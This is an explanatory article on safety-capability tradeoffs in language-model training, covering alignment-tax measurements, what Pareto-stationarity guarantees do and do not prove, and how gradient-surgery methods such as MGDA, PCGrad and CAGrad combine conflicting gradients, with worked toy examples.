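# What Pareto-stationarity guarantees tell us about safety-capability tradeoffs

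## What are the safety-capability frontier and the alignment tax?

Developers usually want a language model to be both capable and safe. A capable model can, for example, answer questions correctly or write working code. A safe model declines to help with serious harm and avoids taking damaging actions itself. Training for one of these goals can reduce performance on the other. The safety-capability frontier is the set of achievable pairs of safety and capability scores at which neither score can rise unless the other falls. The alignment tax is the capability lost in making a model safer.

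Suppose the developer applies a safety intervention, such as an extra round of training on examples of refusals, and wants to know whether the resulting model is on the frontier and, if so, where. Some training methods come with a mathematical proof about Pareto stationarity that seems relevant. Pareto stationarity means roughly that no small change to the model improves both safety and capability at once. How much the developer can conclude from such a proof depends on exactly what a frontier is, and a very small model is enough to show this.

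### A model with two weights

Training adjusts a model's parameters, or weights, so as to shrink a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some objective. Take a model with only two weights, a and b, and two losses:

safety loss = (a − 1)² + b²

capability loss = (a + 1)² + b²

The safety loss is zero only at a = 1, b = 0, and the capability loss is zero only at a = −1, b = 0, so no setting makes both zero. Any value of b other than 0 raises both losses.

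The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly takes small steps in the opposite direction. At a = 0, b = 2, both losses equal 5 and the safety gradient is (−2, 4). A step against this gradient, one tenth of its length, leads to a = 0.2, b = 1.6. The safety loss falls to 3.2 and the capability loss to 4, although the step was calculated from the safety loss alone. Further steps move in a straight line toward a = 1, b = 0, and the capability loss drops to about 3.2 before rising back to 4.

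| Setting (a, b) | Safety loss | Capability loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2), the start | 5 | 5 | dominated |
| (0.6, 0.8), partway | 0.8 | 3.2 | dominated |
| (1, 0), end of safety-only training | 0 | 4 | Pareto optimal |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.64 | 1.44 | Pareto optimal |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | Pareto optimal |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, the setting (0.2, 0) dominates the partway point. A model is Pareto optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the frontier is the set of scores that Pareto-optimal models reach. In this example, the Pareto-optimal models have b = 0 and a between −1 and 1, and the frontier is the curve on which the square roots of the two losses add up to 2. A trained model's operating point is its pair of scores.

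Nobody can work out the true frontier exactly for a model with billions of weights. Researchers can plot an empirical frontier, made up of the trained models that no other trained model dominates, but the true frontier may lie well beyond it. They usually plot benchmark scores, which training influences only indirectly, through losses.

### Reaching the frontier, choosing a place on it, moving it

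Three different claims about a training method are easy to confuse: that it reaches the frontier, that it reaches a desirable point on the frontier, and that it moves the frontier outward.

Training the toy model on safety alone reaches the frontier, but with a capability loss of 4, the worst value on the curve. So a proof that a method ends at a Pareto-optimal model would not show that the model is desirable. To judge that, the developer needs a preference between safety and capability, which the frontier does not supply. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common way to express one: maximize the expected helpfulness reward while keeping the expected safety reward above a threshold τ. In practice, according to the guide, developers replace the threshold with a weighted reward, α times helpfulness plus (1 − α) times safety, and tune α, typically to between 0.6 and 0.8.

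Whether a method moves the frontier depends on what counts as attainable. If the architecture, the data and the two measures stay fixed, and "attainable" means any setting of the weights, then no optimizer can move the true frontier. A better optimizer can only find points that were already attainable, which pushes the empirical frontier outward. Changing the network, however, can move the true frontier. Suppose the toy model gains a third weight c, and the losses become (a − 1 + c)² + b² and (a + 1 − c)² + b². Both are zero at a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, so the tradeoff disappears. An "improved frontier" in a paper may therefore mean that the method searched better or that it enlarged what the model could do, and these two claims need different evidence.

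### How developers train for safety

Experiments on safety-capability tradeoffs repeatedly use four training methods. All four start from a base model, which has learned to continue text but, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, does not yet follow instructions.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on demonstrations. People or other models write the desired response to each prompt. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the model assigns to that response, computed by adding the negative log probabilities of its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). For safety, the demonstrations include refusals of harmful requests. The method is simple and its gradient is exact for each batch of examples, but a demonstration doesn't show which of two imperfect answers is worse.

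In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's comparisons of responses. The reward model's loss for a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂ is −log σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the reward and the sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also describes "verifiable" rewards, which a simple deterministic function computes without a learned reward model, for instance by checking a final answer or running a program. In both cases the developer estimates the gradient from sampled responses,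 so the estimate is noisy.

A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keeps the trained model close to a reference model, usually the one from which training began. For each response, the developer takes the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, multiplies it by a coefficient β, and subtracts the result from the reward. Averaged over responses, that log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The penalty's original purpose was to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model, but developers often use it in the hope that it will also protect capabilities the reward does not measure.

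Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from comparisons without training a separate reward model. Each example is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The loss is −log σ(β(d₁ − d₂)), where d₁ is the log of the ratio of the trained model's probability for the chosen response to the reference model's, and d₂ is the same quantity for the rejected response. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and β, usually 0.1, again controls how far the model may drift from the reference.

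*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) shows how training with DPO can move a model along a tradeoff without improving the tradeoff. Plaut trained four open-weight models, of 7 to 14 billion parameters, on safety, on helpfulness, on one after the other in both orders, and on the average of the two. He tested them on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a model uses simulated tools and is scored separately for safety and helpfulness. Across all these configurations, the two scores lay close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77), and training on both at once only added another point along it. But the training data contained responses that scored well on both, such as using the tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options. This suggests the line was not the true frontier, though many of those responses came from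 other models, and the four may not have been able to match them. Plaut did not try methods designed for multiple objectives, which might have done better.

### Where the term "alignment tax" comes from

The term "alignment tax" is older than the measurements. A reader's summary beneath alignment researcher Paul Christiano's 2019 talk *AI alignment landscape* describes it as "extra technical cost for safety". According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic entry *alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished between getting developers to accept this tax and doing research to reduce it.

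*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, reported early measurements of the alignment tax in language models. It compared scores on each task with and without a long prompt of 14 example conversations, all polite and helpful. On two tests of Python programming, small models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models of 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt, but formatting details affected the score much more. Prompting is a mild intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger ones might well reduce performance.

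OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, showed a much larger alignment tax. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that reinforcement learning lowered scores on several public tests. They wanted to avoid such a tax because it gives people a reason to use unaligned models, so they mixed in updates on the original pretraining text during reinforcement learning, weighted by a coefficient γ. The table gives scores for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. "Few-shot" prompts contained worked examples, and "zero-shot" prompts did not.

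| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning only | With pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading), few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

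The few-shot rows support the usual account that mixing removed most of the tax, but in the zero-shot DROP row the score roughly halved and hardly recovered. The size of the tax therefore depended on how the testers wrote the prompt. This fits the advice in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) to measure safety and utility jointly under stated protocols and not to assume that a loss is unavoidable.

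Ouyang and colleagues also ran sweeps, series of training runs that differ in one setting, on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Raising γ to 20 or more undid the regressions on the two reading tests, with some loss of reward. Raising the KL coefficient, even to 2.0, a hundred times its default, did not undo them and cut the reward sharply. Each run is an operating point, so the two sweeps roughly compare two tradeoff curves, and pretraining updates gave the better curve on those tests.

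It may be a mistake to treat these numbers as the capability lost to safety, though. During training, labelers prioritized helpfulness to the user over harmlessness, so InstructGPT mostly gained instruction-following in exchange for its lost points. The remedy, adding pretraining updates, may also have had drawbacks on other measures. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 to 75% with reinforcement learning alone, but was 69% with pretraining updates. With two other prompt formats for the same test, adding the updates raised the score in one and lowered it in the other.

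*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates performance taxes (lower scores than an unaligned baseline), development taxes (researchers' time, computing, and pay for labelers), and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before a model is ready). Leike proposes measuring a performance tax by the extra computing the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match the baseline's score. If the model must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30% (Leike's post gives 40%, apparently a slip). The tax can also be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises scores.

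These results come from models several generations old, and the costs may not carry over to current ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviewed the evidence on model size and found that RLHF had lowered the scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. But the review covers few model families, and most of the comparisons in it involve only two to five model sizes.

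### The usual definition

Only the performance tax concerns the frontier, and researchers usually measure it as a difference in benchmark score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write it out:

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training)

where Φ is the score on a set of general capability tests. This difference leaves out how much safety the lost capability bought. It also leaves out what other settings, or other methods, would have achieved, so a small tax can belong to a dominated model and a large one to a Pareto-optimal model.

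In the toy example, safety-only training lowers the capability loss from 5 to 4, so the usual definition gives a negative tax even though the resulting model has the worst capability on the frontier. The definition also compares only two endpoints and leaves out the settings between them. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), raising an alignment-strength setting from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 16.7 points, and Llama3.1-8B's by only 2.3. Their TruthfulQA scores rose by 4.7 and 6.8 points respectively, so the model that lost less also gained more. Neither pair of endpoints shows whether a setting of 1 would have kept most of the gain with a fraction of the loss. Answering that requires the curve between the endpoints, and some recent definitions start from such a curve. Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment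 Tax?*, derives a frontier between safety and capability, while Canale measures the capability lost at a fixed safety target.

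## What does a Pareto-stationarity guarantee prove?

To measure an alignment tax against a curve, a developer needs to know whether a trained model is on the frontier. A proof that training ends at a Pareto-stationary point does not establish this in general, because Pareto stationarity depends only on the slopes of the losses at one setting of the parameters. To be Pareto optimal, that setting must also hold up in comparison with every other setting. The two conditions are equivalent for some losses, including those of the two-weight model above, but for others a Pareto-stationary point can be far from the frontier.

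### Two definitions of one condition

For a small step in a direction v, a loss with gradient g changes at a rate equal to the inner product g·v, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the inner product is negative, the loss falls. *STIMULUS* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines a setting of the parameters as Pareto stationary if it has no "common descent direction", meaning a direction that makes the inner product negative for every loss.

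*A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) defines a setting as Pareto stationary if some non-negative loss weights, adding up to 1, make the weighted gradients sum to zero. With two losses, this means λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ = 0 for some λ from 0 to 1, so either at least one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions.

Sampaio (2026), in *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization*, uses Gordan's theorem, a classical result about linear inequalities, to prove that the definitions are equivalent. For two losses, this can be proved with elementary steps.

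Suppose first that the gradients cancel for some λ. Then λ(g₁·v) + (1 − λ)(g₂·v) = 0 for every direction v. A weighted average of two negative numbers is negative, so g₁·v and g₂·v cannot both be negative, and no common descent direction exists.

Now suppose no λ makes them cancel. Let d be the shortest of the mixtures λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂. Its length |d| is more than zero. If g₁·d were less than |d|², moving slightly from d toward g₁ would produce a shorter mixture, which is impossible because d is the shortest. So g₁·d is at least |d|², and by the same reasoning so is g₂·d. Both products are therefore positive, so a small step along −d lowers both losses.

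At the starting point of the two-weight model, a = 0 and b = 2, the safety gradient is (−2, 4) and the capability gradient is (2, 4). Averaging them gives their shortest mixture, (0, 4). A step in the opposite direction, one tenth as long, moves the model to a = 0, b = 1.6 and lowers both losses from 5 to 3.56. When b = 0 and a is between −1 and 1, the gradients are (2a − 2, 0) and (2a + 2, 0). These point in opposite directions, or one of them is zero, so some mixture of them is zero. In this model, the Pareto-stationary settings are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones.

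### When is a stationary point optimal?

Every Pareto-optimal setting is Pareto stationary. If a common descent direction existed, a small enough step along it would lower every loss, and the new setting would dominate the old one.

Whether the converse holds depends on the shape of the losses. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its ends. A setting is weakly Pareto optimal if no other setting is strictly better on every loss. Tanabe, Fukuda and Yamashita (2020), in *Convergence rates analysis of a multiobjective proximal gradient method*, prove a lemma that gives the following for differentiable losses.

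| Shape of the losses | Implication |
|---|---|
| Any | Pareto optimal, or even weakly Pareto optimal, implies Pareto stationary |
| All convex | Pareto stationary implies weakly Pareto optimal |
| All strictly convex | Pareto stationary implies Pareto optimal |

When the losses are convex, no other setting is strictly better than a Pareto-stationary point on every loss. At such a point, some weighted sum of the losses has zero gradient. The sum is also convex, so it has its global minimum there. A setting that was strictly better on every loss would make the sum lower than its minimum, which is impossible.

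This argument doesn't rule out a setting that is better on one loss and equal on the rest, because a loss with zero weight can fall without changing the weighted sum. According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no such setting exists if the losses are convex and all the loss weights are positive. Strict convexity also rules it out, because the weighted sum then has only one minimum.

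Hu and Yu (2025), in *Leveraging Variable Sparsity to Refine Pareto Stationarity in Multi-Objective Optimization*, show that a weakly optimal point can leave some losses far above their minimum. They take three losses, w₀² + w₁², w₀² + w₂² and w₀² + w₃², which are convex but not strictly convex. The only Pareto-optimal setting has all four parameters at zero, but the setting (0, 0, 5, 7) is also Pareto stationary. Its losses are 0, 25 and 49, and the gradient of the first is zero, so putting all the weight on that loss satisfies the definition. *GaussianPSL* (2025) points out that a method whose stopping rule checks only the gradients cannot exclude such points.

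Hu and Yu note that deep learning rarely satisfies even ordinary convexity. For a neural network, then, only the first row of the table normally applies. A model that fails the stationarity test cannot be Pareto optimal, but passing the test does not prove that a model is.

### What does a convergence rate mean?

Training almost never makes the gradients cancel exactly, so convergence theorems use a measure of how close it comes. The usual one is the length of the shortest mixture of the gradients, which Sampaio calls the Pareto stationarity gap. The gap is zero exactly at the Pareto-stationary points, and with a single loss it is the length of the gradient. In the two-weight model, for a between −1 and 1, the gap is 2|b|, twice the distance to the nearest Pareto-optimal setting.

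Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the smallest gap that training encounters in T steps:

smallest gap ≤ √(2LF₀ / (c²T))

Here F is a non-negative function used only in the proof, often the sum of the losses, and F₀ is its starting value. L limits how quickly the gradient of F can change, and c describes how well each step lines up with the direction of steepest descent of F. If each step follows a mixture of the gradients and conflicts with none of them, then c = 1 and F is the sum of the losses.

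Because T is under a square root, halving the bound takes four times as many steps. In the two-weight model F₀ is 10 and L is 4, so the bound is √(80/T), and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 8,000 steps. A method that steps against the shortest mixture, with the theorem's step size of 1/4, halves b at each step and reaches that gap in six steps. The bound is much larger than this model needs because it also covers much harder problems. Sampaio proves that the bound cannot be improved in general for nonconvex losses, because for any deterministic method that uses only loss values and gradients, some problem requires a number of steps proportional to 1/ε² to reach a gap of ε.

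Language-model training estimates its gradients from small batches of data, and this noise slows convergence. Liu and colleagues report that the squared gap shrinks like 1/T with exact gradients, but only like 1/√T for several methods with noisy ones. Reducing the gap itself tenfold would therefore take about 100 times as many steps with exact gradients and 10,000 times as many with noisy ones. Their own algorithm recovers the faster rate, and its basic version does so by periodically computing gradients on the full dataset.

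Three other details limit what a small gap means. The bound applies to the best setting that training visits, which may not be the last one. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) analyzes the gap on the training sample, which can differ from the gap for the expected losses over all data. The gap also depends on the units of the losses. Multiplying the safety loss in the two-weight model by 0.01 reduces the gap at the starting point from 4 to about 0.045, although the model is no closer to the frontier.

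### A stationary point that is far from optimal

A model with one parameter x is enough to separate stationarity from optimality. Let the losses be

capability loss C(x) = (x² − 1)²

safety loss S(x) = (x − 2)²

The capability loss has two minima, at x = −1 and x = 1, with a hump between them. Its slope is 4x(x² − 1), and the slope of the safety loss is 2(x − 2). With only one parameter, we can move only left or right, so a point is Pareto stationary if the two slopes have opposite signs or if either is zero. The safety loss falls to the right until x = 2. The capability loss rises to the right between −1 and 0, and again beyond 1. The Pareto-stationary points are therefore all x from −1 to 0 and from 1 to 2.

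| x | Capability loss | Safety loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 1.56 | 12.25 | not stationary |
| −1 | 0 | 9 | stationary, dominated |
| −0.91 | 0.03 | 8.47 | stationary, dominated |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | stationary, dominated |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Pareto optimal |
| 1.165 | 0.13 | 0.70 | Pareto optimal |
| 2 | 9 | 0 | Pareto optimal |

Every point from 1 to 2 is Pareto optimal, because lowering the safety loss from there requires moving right, which raises the capability loss. But x = 1 dominates every point from −1 to 0. Its capability loss is zero, the minimum, and its safety loss is 1, while the safety loss from −1 to 0 is never below 4.

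Suppose training starts at x = −1.5. Both slopes are negative there (−7.5 for capability and −7 for safety), so small steps to the right lower both losses. At x = −1 the capability loss reaches zero, and any step to the right would raise it. A method whose steps never raise either loss stops there, with a safety loss of 9.

Descent on the equal-weight sum C + S does not stop until about x = 1.165, the only point where the sum's slope, 4x³ − 2x − 4, is zero. Between x = −1 and x = 0, the capability loss rises at a rate of at most 1.54 while the safety loss falls at a rate of at least 4, so the sum keeps falling. The capability loss rises to 1 at x = 0, returns to zero at x = 1, and ends at 0.13. The final point is Pareto optimal, and training could reach it only by making capability temporarily worse.

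Descent on the weighted sum can also get stuck at a dominated point. With a weight of 0.9 on capability and 0.1 on safety, descent from the same start stops near x = −0.91, where the weighted sum is about 0.87, compared with about 0.10 near x = 1.03. From this start, any capability weight above roughly 0.77 leads to a dominated point on the left.

With one parameter, there is no way around the hump, but a network with billions of parameters might have one. The example therefore shows that this failure can occur even when the guarantee holds, but it doesn't show how often it occurs in real training.

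Tanabe and colleagues measure stationarity and optimality with separate functions. The first depends on the gradients at the current point and is zero exactly when that point is Pareto stationary. The second is the largest amount by which moving to another point, however distant, could lower every loss, and it is zero exactly when the current point is weakly Pareto optimal. At x = −0.5 in the example, the gradient-based function is zero, but moving to x = 1 would lower both losses by at least 0.56. Tanabe and colleagues' convergence rate for nonconvex losses bounds only the gradient-based function.

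### What the guarantee leaves open

Minimizing one loss and ignoring the other produces a Pareto-stationary point, no matter how high the other loss is. The gradient of the minimized loss is zero, so putting all the weight on that loss satisfies the definition. In the example, x = 2 qualifies with a capability loss of 9. If refusing every request minimized some safety loss, a model that refused everything would qualify too. Even a local maximum of one loss qualifies, as x = 0 does for the capability loss.

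Ordinary gradient descent on a weighted sum of the objectives has the same guarantee as the specialized methods. Where the gradient of a weighted sum is zero, the individual gradients cancel under those weights. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, define a Pareto-stationary point as a stationary point of some weighted sum. The guarantee also carries over to nearly stationary points because, as Sampaio notes, the gap from Pareto stationarity is never larger than the gradient of any such sum. Hu and colleagues derive the same 1/√T rate for the equal-weight sum as for several gradient-surgery methods. They also show that training can switch between non-conflicting methods from step to step and still converge. A proof of Pareto stationarity is therefore no evidence that a gradient-surgery method balances safety and capability better than a weighted sum.

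The guarantee also doesn't determine where on the frontier training ends, even if training reaches it. In the example, x = 1 has a capability loss of 0 and x = 2 has a capability loss of 9, yet both are Pareto optimal. Ye and Liu say a key disadvantage of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which steps against the shortest mixture of the gradients, is that its endpoint depends on the starting point and the training configuration in ways that are hard to control.

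An experiment by Hu and colleagues shows how different the endpoints can be. They trained a small network to predict people's income level, with one loss for accuracy and two for unfairness between groups. All the methods in the table have a guarantee of converging to Pareto stationarity. DualProj adjusts a proposed step so that it conflicts with none of the losses, and UPGrad averages several such adjusted steps.

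| Method | Accuracy (%), higher is better | First unfairness measure (%), lower is better | Second unfairness measure (%), lower is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | 75.70 | 61.04 | 7.56 |
| UPGrad | 77.66 | 62.36 | 6.97 |
| DualProj | 79.02 | 53.97 | 6.20 |

DualProj did better than both other methods on all three scores. This is close to a real example of a dominated stationary point, but the scores differ from the training losses, and MGDA may have been some way from stationarity when training ended. Hu and colleagues also say they ran the experiments to check their theory, not to rank methods. Still, a developer who knew only that each method had a convergence proof could not have predicted these differences.

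The guarantee may also be uninformative for a very large network. If a single setting of the parameters minimizes every training loss, the training losses involve no tradeoff there, and all the gradients are zero, so they cancel under any loss weights. This happens in the two-weight model once it gains its third weight, because both losses are then zero at a = 0, b = 0, c = 1. Two networks could both reach such a point and still respond differently to prompts outside the training data, and stationarity would not distinguish them. A network cannot minimize every loss at once if one dataset contains a refusal of some request and another contains a full answer to the same request, because no network can give both responses with certainty.

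### Why researchers use it anyway

The best defense of Pareto stationarity is that stronger guarantees are impractical for nonconvex losses. *An Adaptive Projected-Gradient Algorithm for Sample-Average Approximations of Stochastic Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that optimality requires comparisons over every possible setting. Stationarity can be checked from the gradients at one setting. Liu and colleagues add that finding a Pareto-optimal point is NP-hard in general, meaning researchers know of no efficient method that works in every case and doubt that one exists. Theorems about training on a single nonconvex loss usually have the same limitation, since they show that the gradient becomes small, not that training finds the best possible network. It would be odd to reject a method for two losses because it doesn't guarantee optimality when ordinary gradient descent doesn't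 either.

A developer can also compute the gap for a trained model and, if it is clearly above zero, conclude that the model is not on the frontier. A small step against the shortest mixture lowers each loss at a rate of at least the square of the gap, so a large gap means that training has missed an easy improvement. With a gap of 0.5, for example, subtracting η times the shortest mixture from the parameters, for a small η, lowers every loss by about 0.25η or more.

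This reasoning covers only improvements that show up in the slopes of the losses. In the example, the gap is zero at x = 0, but a small step right to x = 0.1 lowers both losses, from 1 and 4 to 0.98 and 3.61. The capability loss has zero slope at the top of the hump, so its improvement shows up only in the curvature.

Some methods have an advantage that stationarity doesn't capture. Hu and Yu explain that MGDA lowers all the losses at once if the steps are small enough, which descent on a weighted sum cannot guarantee. Starting from x = 1, descent on the equal-weight sum raises the capability loss from 0 to 0.13, whereas MGDA stays at x = 1. A developer fine-tuning a model that already works well might value this protection more than convergence to a stationary point.

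### Stricter versions of stationarity

Hu and Yu propose a stricter condition, refined Pareto stationarity, that excludes some of the spurious points. It divides the parameters into blocks and requires the gradients to cancel within each block, counting only the losses that depend on that block. In their three-loss example, each parameter forms its own block. Only the first loss depends on w₁, so its slope with respect to w₁ must be zero, which happens only when w₁ is zero. The same reasoning applies to w₂ and w₃, so only the Pareto-optimal setting remains.

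With the wrong blocks, a setting can satisfy the refined condition without being Pareto stationary. For the losses (w₁ − w₂)² + w₁² and (w₁ − w₂)² + w₂², only (0, 0) is Pareto stationary, but if each parameter is treated as a separate block, every setting with w₁ = w₂ satisfies the condition. Hu and Yu avoid this by drawing a graph that links each loss to the parameters it depends on, merging parameters that lie on a common cycle into one block, and repeating until no cycles remain. They prove that, for the resulting blocks, every Pareto-optimal setting satisfies the refined condition and every setting that satisfies it is Pareto stationary. If each loss is also strictly convex in the parameters it depends on, the refined condition is equivalent to Pareto optimality.

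This refinement usually changes nothing for a language model. If the safety loss and the capability loss both depend on all the parameters, any two parameters lie on a common cycle, so the procedure merges all the parameters into one block and the refined condition becomes the ordinary one. The refinement could help if a developer gave each objective some parameters of its own. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) applies a related blockwise condition to training in several languages. But when every loss depends on every parameter, checking blocks separately weakens the test, because each block can use different loss weights.

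Other work addresses how to choose a point on the frontier. Roy et al. (2025), in *Preference Optimization on Pareto Sets*, assume that the developer has a preference function that scores the Pareto-optimal settings, and they define stationarity relative to that function. Their algorithm converges to a stationary point at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of steps, and a version of it needs only comparisons between pairs of options, like those people provide in RLHF. The proof requires strongly convex losses, a stricter condition than strict convexity, so it doesn't extend to the training losses of a neural network.

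## Where do gradient-surgery methods stop?

Many endpoints satisfy a Pareto-stationarity guarantee, so where training ends depends on how the method combines the separate gradients into a step. One pair of gradients is enough to compare the three standard methods, MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad.

Suppose that at some point in training the capability gradient is (2, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Their inner product is −2, so they conflict, and a small step against either one alone raises the other loss. Gradient descent on the unweighted sum of the losses steps against (1, 1), whose inner product is 2 with the capability gradient and 0 with the safety gradient. The step therefore lowers the capability loss and leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order.

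### Three ways to combine the gradients

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted MGDA, which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012, to deep networks. MGDA steps against the shortest mixture of the gradients, wg₁ + (1 − w)g₂, and for two gradients a formula gives w:

w = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / |g₂ − g₁|²

A result below 0 becomes 0, and a result above 1 becomes 1. With the capability gradient as g₁ and the safety gradient as g₂, w is 4/10, so MGDA steps against 0.4(2, 0) + 0.6(−1, 1) = (0.2, 0.6). Both losses then fall at a rate of 0.4. No other direction of the same length would make the slower-falling loss fall faster. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point.

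*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients". If two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that points against the other. The capability gradient becomes g₁ − (g₁·g₂/|g₂|²)g₂, which turns (2, 0) into (1, 1). The same operation turns the safety gradient from (−1, 1) into (0, 1), and PCGrad steps against the sum of the two results, (1, 2). Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex losses and a small enough step size, PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, because there the projections reduce both to zero.

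CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, starts from the average gradient g₀, here (0.5, 0.5). Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, define its direction d as the solution of this problem:

maximize the smaller of g₁·d and g₂·d, subject to |d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|

The constant c sets how far the step may depart from the average gradient. With c = 0 the method is gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows it approaches MGDA. With c = 0.5 the solution is (0.25, 0.75), and both losses fall at a rate of 0.5.

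| Method | Direction | Capability weight : safety weight | Fall in capability loss | Fall in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (1, 1) | 1 : 1 | 2 | 0 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.6) | 2 : 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| PCGrad | (1, 2) | 3 : 4 | 2 | 1 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.75) | 2 : 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The falls are rates per unit of step size, so the ratio between them matters more than their absolute size. Every direction in the table is a weighted sum of the same two gradients. A developer who set the weights to 2 : 3 by hand would step in the same direction as MGDA. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad's projections in general amount to multiplying each gradient by a factor of at least 1, which changes from step to step. In the example the factors are 1.5 for capability and 2 for safety. So with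 two objectives, gradient surgery is a rule for changing the weights of a weighted sum during training.

### Why CAGrad follows the average loss

MGDA and CAGrad move in the same direction in this example, but they can stop in different places. Suppose the capability and safety gradients become exactly opposite, (2, 0) and (−1, 0). MGDA's weights of 1/3 and 2/3 cancel them, so it stops, as does PCGrad. CAGrad with c = 0.5 keeps its direction within 0.25 of the average gradient, (0.5, 0), so the direction can't be zero. It steps against (0.25, 0), which lowers the capability loss at a rate of 0.5 and raises the safety loss at a rate of 0.25.

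The proof that CAGrad ends at a stationary point of the average loss turns this observation into a bound. Because d lies within c|g₀| of g₀,

2g₀·d = |g₀|² + |d|² − |d − g₀|² ≥ (1 − c²)|g₀|² + |d|²

Let H limit how quickly the gradients can change. A step of size α, with α at most 1/H, then lowers the average loss by at least αg₀·d − (α/2)|d|². By the inequality above, this is at least (α/2)(1 − c²)|g₀|². If c is below 1, every step therefore lowers the average loss by at least a fixed multiple of |g₀|². Because the average loss is bounded below, these decreases must shrink to zero, and so must g₀.

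Because of the factor 1 − c², a wider search also raises the bound on the number of steps. At c = 0.5 the bound is 4/3 of the bound for ordinary descent, and at c = 0.9 it is more than five times as large. At c = 1 or above, the allowed directions include zero, so the argument fails. CAGrad may then stop at Pareto-stationary points where the gradient of the average loss is not zero.

For nonconvex losses, the theorem establishes only that the endpoint for c below 1 is a stationary point of the average loss, as it is for ordinary descent on that average, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a minimum. The average also doesn't have to weight the losses equally. The proof allows g₀ to be the gradient of another objective, so a developer who cares more about safety could weight the safety loss 0.8 and the capability loss 0.2.

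### The starting point can act as a weight

In the two-weight model, safety is best at a = 1, b = 0 and capability at a = −1, b = 0. Suppose training starts at a = 0.6, b = 2. The safety gradient is (−0.8, 4) and the capability gradient is (3.2, 4). MGDA gives safety a weight of 0.8 and capability a weight of 0.2. The combined gradient is (0, 4), so only b changes. The weights stay the same at every later step, so training ends at a = 0.6, b = 0. The table shows where each method ends when the steps are very small.

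| Method | Endpoint (a, b) | Safety loss | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGDA | (0.6, 0) | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| PCGrad | about (0.15, 0) | 0.72 | 1.32 |
| CAGrad with c below 1, or plain sum | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

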